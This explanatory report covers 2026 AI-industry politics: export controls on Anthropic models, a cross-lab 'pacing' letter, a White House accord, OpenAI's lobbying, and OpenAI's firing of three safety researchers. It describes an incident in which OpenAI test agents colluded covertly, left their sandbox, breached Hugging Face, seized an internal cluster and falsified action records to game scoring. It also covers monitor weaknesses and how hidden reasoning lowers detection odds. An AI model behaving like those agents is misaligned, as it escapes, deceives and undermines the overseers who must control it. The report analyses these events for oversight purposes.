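On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The order barred every foreign national from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably separate foreign customers from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Saunders describes in *AIPolitics 21*.

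The order came after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the White House that its researchers had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities that it was supposed to withhold. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competitors' models could do the same things. The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that the two sides settled the matter on 30 June.

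The export controls, like the Pentagon's designation, applied to the whole company. They were a blunt way to get one safeguard repaired, since foreign researchers who could have helped lost access along with everyone else. Two days earlier, Anthropic had proposed a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts, and officials then used much the same power without that process.

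Amazon has no ordinary vote at Anthropic, but its report to the White House affected the company more than most shareholders' votes do. Amazon probably did not want a shutdown, because it sells Claude to its own cloud customers, but it could not control what the government did after receiving the report.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which writes the laws, but nobody elected Amodei or his researchers. Officials said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the Pentagon obeys the law. A further contractual limit would therefore mostly give a company the power to judge whether the military is obeying the law. Altman made a related point, saying it was "bad for society" if companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who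 was in power.

There is also a practical worry, because a commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission in an emergency. A Pentagon official said that when Amodei was asked about a missile attack that left only minutes to respond, he answered in effect that the military could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let Claude be used for missile defence, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The worry remains even if the official's account is untrue.

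In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and so made Claude useless to Pentagon suppliers. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview. His description conflicts with Anthropic's court filing, unless he meant the terms from before the company made its concessions.

The democratic argument is convincing about who commands the military, but less so as a reason to punish a supplier that states its conditions openly, because the government can buy from someone else, as it did within hours on 27 February. The argument is stronger when there is no good substitute. Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems that month, so Anthropic's refusal came closer to a veto than an ordinary company's would.

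"Lawful" is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because Congress has written few rules about autonomous weapons and the executive largely interprets the law for itself in classified work. Amodei also doesn't challenge anyone's authority by raising reliability, since a manufacturer may know better than the buyer whether its product is fit for a particular purpose.

### Why the staff took different sides

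Google's leaders wanted the Maven contract in 2018, so employees who opposed it had to make it more trouble than it was worth. In 2026, Anthropic's leaders had already adopted the two limits, and the threat came from outside the company. The designation endangered researchers' work, sales staff's customer relationships and everyone's equity, so even employees who usually disagreed with Amodei had a reason to support him. Judging by their public support, employees probably looked more united than they were, because anyone who thought he should sign had little to gain by posting about it.

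At Google and OpenAI, however, employees opposed their leaders in 2026, as Google's employees had in 2018, but this time they mostly lost. Belfield had credited AI researchers with substantial bargaining power, but the protesters could not stop either company from signing. A smaller share of Google's staff protested than in 2018, and its leaders had already dropped the pledge that the earlier protest won. The Pentagon had also let Google leave Maven without punishment, whereas in 2026 executives could see that Anthropic had been penalized for refusing, so employees had to persuade them to risk a much larger penalty.

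Anthropic's stand may also have weakened the objectors at OpenAI by giving them somewhere else to work. Hirschman argued that being able to leave an organization can make people less likely to push for change from within. The government's pressure therefore united Anthropic's staff behind the two limits, while at Google and OpenAI it helped the executives who wanted to sign.

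## The Pacing the Frontier letter and OpenAI's change of policy

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders in an open letter to refuse certain military uses of AI, but mostly failed. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, people at the same companies and several others published another letter, Pacing the Frontier. This time, some of their leaders signed too. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, especially of AI research done by AI.

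### One request to Washington

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, they warned, and society might need to buy time. But they said that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow everyone together. The full text, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, ends with a single request that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

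The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They also did not say how fast would be too fast, or who should decide when to use the tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he knew wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party's support, rather than a pause now.

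The letter asked for so little that people with very different opinions could sign it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. His colleague Vie McCoy was "not in favor of stopping", and another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban. The Decoder also noted the signatories' disagreements. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could mean fixing leaky test environments or preventing the replacement of humanity. In reply, thezvi wrote that the ambiguity was deliberate and right. The ambiguity won signatures, but it will not help officials much in finding out what pace the signatories would accept.

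Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they went to the government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers each get 6 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each developer then does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 9 beats 6 and 4 beats 1, so even a sincere promise from the rival would not make slowing down the better choice. In the earlier example about the Pentagon's demands, by contrast, a company that felt sure its rival would refuse had a good reason to refuse as well.

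A penalty of more than 3 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both cases. But if inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty must exceed 12. An agreement therefore depends heavily on how well outsiders can detect a hidden training run, which is a good reason to ask for technical tools as well as legal ones.

### Who signed

The number of signatories rose quickly. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 on the evening of 28 July, and Nolan reports more than 1,200 the next day. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August.

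A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list on the first evening under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134 signatories in that copy, 267 are anonymous. That is less than a quarter, compared with about half of the February letter's signatories at one stage.

Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, compared slightly later counts from the same evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

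| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The figure in the last row is too high, because the signatures include people from other parts of Google. OpenAI's share is also far smaller than in November 2023, when nearly the whole staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. But senior scientists were much better represented than other staff. OpenAI's signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; Mark Chen, the chief research officer; and Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The chief scientists of Meta's AI division and of Thinking Machines, a younger AI company, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of safety and alignment.

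Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter. Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned, as did Evan Hubinger, who later publicly agreed with him. thezvi does not list Altman among OpenAI's senior signatories, and found xAI to be the only major developer conspicuously missing.

### How much of a revolt it was

By the day after publication, both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Anthropic mentioned that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help the US government and other companies build the means to do so.

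On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Its employees who signed the letter eight weeks later were therefore supporting company policy and took no obvious risk.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Altman told reporters on 29 July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Axios reported him as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, but Axios' *AI's manifesto war* attributes that help to OpenAI's researchers. The difference matters because researchers who help draft a letter are putting pressure on their company if they act on their own initiative, but lobbying for it if they have its approval.

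Meta's employees came closest to open dissent. On the day the letter appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, published an essay arguing that the safest course was to give everyone access to very powerful AI. His chief scientist and his director of alignment signed the letter anyway, and 62 people at Meta had signed by that evening. Even there, nobody threatened to leave or asked Zuckerberg to stop anything.

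Pacing the Frontier was a coalition of staff and leaders across several companies. The signatories addressed the US government rather than their employers, so an executive could agree with them without giving up a release date or any computing power. A company that cares only about profit would also agree, since it would lose much less from a slowdown that binds its competitors than from slowing down alone. But the scientists gave the appeal credibility that executives could not. When Altman or Amodei asks for regulation, opponents can accuse him of trying to hold back smaller rivals. They will find it harder to say this of hundreds of researchers at competing companies.

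### From the September calls to the White House accord

In September Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk said that safety measures needed time to catch up. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) links these appeals to a growing number of incidents in which AI agents went out of control. The letter may have made the appeals easier to make, but the incidents alone could explain them. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, played down the danger and said each company was responsible for the safety of its own products.

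President Trump did not want a slowdown either. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. Later that day he and six executives signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang signed for their companies, along with Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

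Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team make sure those controls work. An independent outside auditor should assess them, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the text contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also planned to name an overseer and a committee of about ten people, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026).

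The signatories of the July letter did not get what they had asked for, because none of these measures limits the speed of development or is international. OpenAI already had a board committee of roughly the required kind. The outside audit was the most promising part. The accord says it may later "make sense to codify" the measures in law. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies assessing only their own. Amodei said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

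### Brockman's donations

Brockman signed the accord as OpenAI's president, but he had also been one of the largest donors to a campaign against strict AI laws. He and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The other main donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which has invested in OpenAI. Together they gave $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

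The group's best-known target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. According to Mission Local's analysis of election filings from January 2025 to June 2026, 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000. One gave $200,000 to a committee backing him, and two gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future. Seventeen employees gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, the author of the Californian safety bill that OpenAI had opposed in 2024.

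These donations total $584,000, about 1/43 of what the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future. They show that some staff disagreed with Brockman strongly enough to donate, but there were too few donors to show what a workforce of ten thousand thought. At Anthropic, staff and leadership gave to the same side. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation, and five employees gave it a total of $2.2 million.

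Brockman's colleagues also objected at work. One employee told Transformer, for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that staff had pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), in which it said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of the statement that day.

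Two researchers, Jason Wolfe and Shantanu Jain, publicly welcomed the statement, and both signed the pacing letter eight weeks later. But Lehane had advised on creating Leading the Future, although OpenAI says he has no current role in it. In May the head of its sister organisation, Build American AI, texted Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company paid for anything.

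At the end of September, The New York Times reported that the Brockmans had dropped a plan to give another $25 million. In an internal message quoted in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*, Brockman wrote that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that the couple had no plans to donate more "at this time". Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that the first $25 million had already gone. In late October, the super PAC was still spending in at least 48 congressional races.

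### Illinois and California

OpenAI changed its positions on state laws over the same months. It had supported a bill in Illinois that would have shielded AI companies from liability, which disappointed many of its safety-minded employees. In May it stopped supporting that bill and endorsed SB 315, which requires developers to be open about their safety plans and to let outside auditors check them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before over his work on California's safety law, was pleasantly surprised. He told Politico for *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that he had expected the company to lobby for a law without audits, like those of California and New York.

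OpenAI announced its support for two California bills on AI auditing only after the legislature had passed them. Lehane (2026) made the announcement in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September, the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and rules to keep them independent.

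OpenAI's endorsement could not have influenced the legislators' votes, though a company that opposed the bills might still have asked Newsom to veto them. The endorsement also committed OpenAI to little, because neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. But it put OpenAI at odds with the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In the same post, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

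### What moved OpenAI

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) gives much of the credit for these changes to a small group of elite researchers. Companies compete for them with pay packages that have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, so they can criticise company strategy in public with little fear. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped push OpenAI away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best scientists. This extends Belfield's earlier argument about bargaining power from military contracts to lobbying.

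OpenAI told Curi that it welcomed internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately came from "what we're seeing in our own technology". Lehane wrote much the same in September, when he admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before and attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. The timing in California supports his explanation, because OpenAI had concluded only days earlier that its Astra model had reached the company's highest danger level. His explanation fits Illinois less well, since OpenAI switched its support from one bill to another there two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The models that had alarmed Washington that spring included Mythos, which came from Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

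Others close to the companies described a more calculating response, saying that executives had stopped simply resisting regulation and tried to get the rules they preferred, because the public was turning against AI and some regulation looked inevitable. Lehane had said as much on the record in May, when he told Politico that the large Democratic states were always going to regulate and the question was "what kind". Under his plan, which he called "reverse federalism", similar laws in enough big states would amount to a national standard. The laws OpenAI favoured mostly required transparency and avoided new liability.

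Lehane's strategy explains why OpenAI wanted a law in Illinois, but not why it accepted compulsory audits there when California and New York had required less. Staff pressure could explain why it did. If OpenAI expected to face some law anyway, audits would add relatively little burden, and keeping the goodwill of a few dozen researchers might have been reason enough to accept them. Alternatively, Illinois legislators may have insisted on audits, in which case OpenAI would have had to accept them whatever its staff thought.

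The influence of researchers is easiest to document in Brockman's case, because he cited the effect on colleagues as a reason in his own message. But Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, claimed the decision as a victory for politicians who had made the super PAC toxic. Casar and the employees could both be right, since bad publicity outside the company was part of what distracted people inside it.

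OpenAI's new positions on the state bills are public record, but the evidence that staff influenced them comes mainly from the unnamed employee who described the May meeting and the unnamed people who spoke to Curi. Researchers have an interest in believing that they changed the company's position, and executives have an interest in saying that they led the change themselves. The order of events in Illinois supports the researchers' version. In California, there is little public evidence of their role beyond the researchers' own accounts.

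### Negotiating with a divided company

Curi reported that officials in Washington have been frustrated with AI companies that oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it was no longer leading on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to the accord. Both people were anonymous. An administration that opposes regulation might well see a company as weak when its scientists persuade it to accept some.

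People who gave their names provide better evidence of confusion. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI's top executives fund it. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* quotes both Kasten and employees who insisted that the super PAC and the company's policy staff held opposite views on some issues. Jain had hoped the June statement would settle this, since staff could now show it to congressional offices. An official who treats OpenAI as a single actor has to guess whether Lehane's posts or Brockman's money better reflect its position.

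The division can also help an outside negotiator. Staff who want stricter rules may support a legislator's proposal against their own executives, making it harder for the company to resist. But the division also makes the company's promises less reliable, because an executive who agrees to something in Washington may face objections from staff. Curi writes that any deal the companies strike, with the administration or with one another, will have to satisfy their top scientists. She adds that researchers complicated Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon, but gives no details. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is a counterexample, since the company signed it over its employees' objections and kept it after some of them left.

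The accord is weak evidence that the White House official's praise was deserved. It asked OpenAI for little beyond what the company was already doing or promising, so neither Brockman nor the researchers had much reason to resist it. A binding limit on the speed of development would divide Brockman and the researchers more, and would show officials whether the person who signs for OpenAI can deliver what he has promised.

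## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that Greg Brockman signed the White House accord, which calls for independent outside auditors. Two of the researchers had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, and all three wanted outsiders to see more of what the company was doing.

### The attack and who knew about it

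In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. About 1,200 AI agents, each supposed to work alone, found a way to leave one another messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Over the following week they also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. The company said its customers' data was not affected.

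Many of the test's tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make cheating look like success. They had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, so the attack did not improve their results.

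Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the agents' message board but let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the board or understand what it meant. They repaired the damaged system and restarted the tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

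It is hard to say when OpenAI as a company knew about the problem. Someone there knew in May, but the people with authority to stop the tests apparently did not understand it until the second half of July.

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July. Soon afterwards METR publicly urged AI companies to let outsiders investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, The Decoder reported. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, study the attack. Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to do so.

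The three investigators were to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. It also set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and most of the takeover of its own systems. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the company's safeguards worked, or how its staff had responded, including the decision to ignore the June alert.

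Within those limits, OpenAI gave them substantial access. It first offered two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they spoke at some length with nine researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing. They could not search its systems themselves or question the model behind most of the attack.

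Three people had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5 percent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues admit that the agents made errors and say they could not rule out deliberate deception.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. The investigators were allowed to say that something was missing, and they wrote that no undisclosed cut was important to their conclusions. In June, by contrast, METR (2026) had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the whole post.

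The terms of the investigation caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction published in Hindustan Times, describes both concerns. Because Glaese was in charge of safety, the disagreement was not simply between safety staff and commercial staff. Her concern was reasonable, since METR also works inside OpenAI's competitors. Korbak's was reasonable too, because investigators who see only what a company selects must rely on its account of everything else.

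In a separate, more secretive exercise, METR and Redwood each placed a researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that monitors its agents. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary in October, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

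The August report on Hugging Face took six days' work and had large effects. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic less than two weeks later, told the Journal that the report had shaken him. On 12 September, after his resignation had drawn worldwide attention, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. An executive who already doubted that outsiders should be let in might have seen the same events as a reason to keep them out.

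### Readable reasoning and secret designs

Since late 2024, leading models have worked through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Monitorability is how well people, or programs working for them, can read those steps and tell what the model is doing. Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later his colleague at OpenAI, led a 2025 paper that described monitorability as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher OpenAI fired, was a co-author, along with people from several competing companies.

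A model that writes down less of its reasoning is harder to monitor. Suppose an agent's plan to cheat appears in four of its reasoning steps, and a monitor will catch it if it sees any one of them. If the model writes down every step, the monitor always catches the plan. If the model writes down only one step in ten, chosen at random, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. It would be lower still if the model left out the incriminating steps more often than the others, which is possible.

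The Hugging Face transcripts are good evidence that readable reasoning is valuable. In at least 96 of them, agents falsified the record of some of their actions, though only in small tests. They seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, and many wrote plainly that the attack went beyond their task. Investigators with only the record of actions would have known much less about why the agents acted this way.

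Companies have a commercial reason to build models that do more of their thinking internally, because such models may be able to reason for longer and more cheaply. No company wants to be the only one to refuse this design. In summer 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal for all companies to avoid it, and Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

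Pachocki shared much of their concern. He had said publicly that monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" and that he wanted to prevent a race towards designs nobody could monitor. But a limit was difficult to discuss with competitors. The companies would have to define how much reasoning a model may do without writing it down, and each would want some way to check the others. Both tasks involve a model's internal design, which is among the most valuable secrets an AI company has. Even asking for a limit can reveal something, because if OpenAI's staff suddenly urge everyone to avoid a particular design, a competitor may conclude that it works.

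A leak then made the subject much more sensitive. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". But Korbak had been investigating why monitorability had dropped in models of Astra's class, so the general worry about monitoring had some basis, even if the article got the design wrong.

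### The leak inquiry

Within weeks OpenAI began an internal investigation. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak and wanted to see messages exchanged with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

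Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information. Investigators had sufficient reason to ask about him, because he had written a proposal against opaque designs, had investigated OpenAI's agents for METR, and was in regular contact with OpenAI's safety staff. None of this is evidence that he leaked anything, and OpenAI has not publicly identified a source.

OpenAI first said that three people had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October, its research leaders added that the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter" the researchers had already published. They said that OpenAI had not fired anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. Their full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach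 of trust’*, does not describe the breach.

The researchers had made their case the day before in a letter to three OpenAI oversight bodies: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for The Information and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive because the article had damaged their work on a cross-company limit. They also mentioned a rumour that one of them had shared a memo meant for the board, an accusation OpenAI had never put to them.

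Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had used both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls deleting messages ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, which may be true, but it also removed the best evidence of what he had and hadn't said.

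The two sides also disagree about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the letter describes an unprecedented investigation during which the company was still working out its policies. The disagreement could be settled fairly easily by checking whether, before Korbak sent the messages, OpenAI had a written rule on how staff should communicate with METR.

Balesni says OpenAI told him in the exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies in posts quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He had shared his proposal with Greenblatt, but says he had removed company secrets first and had OpenAI's authorisation to discuss it. OpenAI says publicly that all three researchers broke its rules on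 sensitive information, but it has not said which information it accuses Balesni of mishandling.

The letter also says that Balesni was working "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" and understood that senior people supported him. The Journal's account mentions only one director and one senior executive. Neither account names them, and OpenAI's statement of 9 October does not address the claim.

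If Balesni is right, part of OpenAI's leadership was encouraging an agreement with competitors while another part was guarding the information that such an agreement would have to cover, so this was not simply a case of a researcher acting against the company. But a director's encouragement is not permission to disclose information, and Balesni may have read more into it than the director intended. A researcher who relies on unwritten support has little protection if the person who gave it stays silent.

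Wang had access to an executive's inbox, which she had needed for recruiting. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening that inbox. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, but it did not, and the executive's messages were mixed with her own. She says that in September she accidentally opened a sensitive message, told the executive within minutes, again asked for the access to be removed, and did not share the message's contents with anyone. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

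OpenAI's records should show how often she opened the executive's messages and whether she had asked for her access to be removed. But the number she opened could be misleading if the two inboxes really did look like one.

### Pretext or breach

All three researchers believe that OpenAI fired them for their work on safety. They had been outspoken. Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang had helped popularise the word "pacing" and had signed the July letter. By her and her colleagues' count, 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed it.

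These posts can support either side. OpenAI had tolerated them, which suggests that criticism alone did not get people fired there. It had also chosen Korbak to work with METR when it could have picked someone more compliant. Yet the company gave none of the three a written explanation, and the reasons it gave Korbak and Balesni concerned contact with outside safety groups, which both say their jobs required.

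The two explanations could also both be true. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules and treated them more harshly because the people involved were on the losing side of an argument about access. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to decide. They would need to know how the company had treated other employees who used Signal or opened the wrong email, and what the undisclosed breach was. OpenAI could have released more, though privacy and the risk of a lawsuit are genuine reasons for an employer to say little.

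Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals made contact with evaluators look dangerous. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but at least some staff probably reacted this way. There was no public sign of a staff revolt like the one that brought Altman back in 2023. thezvi noted that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people still at OpenAI said nothing.

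The letter asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise on embedded evaluators, preserve monitorability, and protect open discussion with outside safety organisations and write clear rules for it. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. Agreeing required little of OpenAI at the time, because the letter did not ask for reinstatement or set any deadline.

### Gebru and Aschenbrenner

Other AI researchers had lost their jobs in similar disputes. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, refused to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, or remove Google employees' names from it, unless the company explained its objections. She set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, but she did not return. Two months later Google fired her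 co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists Aschenbrenner among the few who apparently did not sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return. He later said the supposed leak was a safety and security document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He believed he was really fired for a memo to the board criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

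Balesni's account closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. Both sent a cleaned-up document to an outside researcher and dealt with directors. But OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner a specific reason for his dismissal, and thezvi argues that doing so made the company look worse. That may be why OpenAI was vaguer in 2026.

In each case the company cited a breach of procedure, and the researcher said the real dispute was over the substance of the work. This pattern is suspicious but not conclusive. Researchers who worry about safety have more reason than their colleagues to consult outsiders, so they would break confidentiality rules more often even at a company that enforced them fairly.

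### Whistleblower law and evaluators

Whistleblower law probably would not protect the three researchers' contacts with METR, which OpenAI says made it lose trust in them. California's SB 53 covers reports to public authorities and certain people inside the company about catastrophic danger, but METR is an outside private nonprofit. The federal bill that Congress was considering might not help either, because it mainly covers reports to officials, legislators and supervisors.

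Korbak's case does not fit this kind of law well, because such laws are meant for employees who report their employer, and he says he was doing what his employer had asked. The legal question would then be how much OpenAI had authorised him to disclose, which would depend on his contract and instructions.

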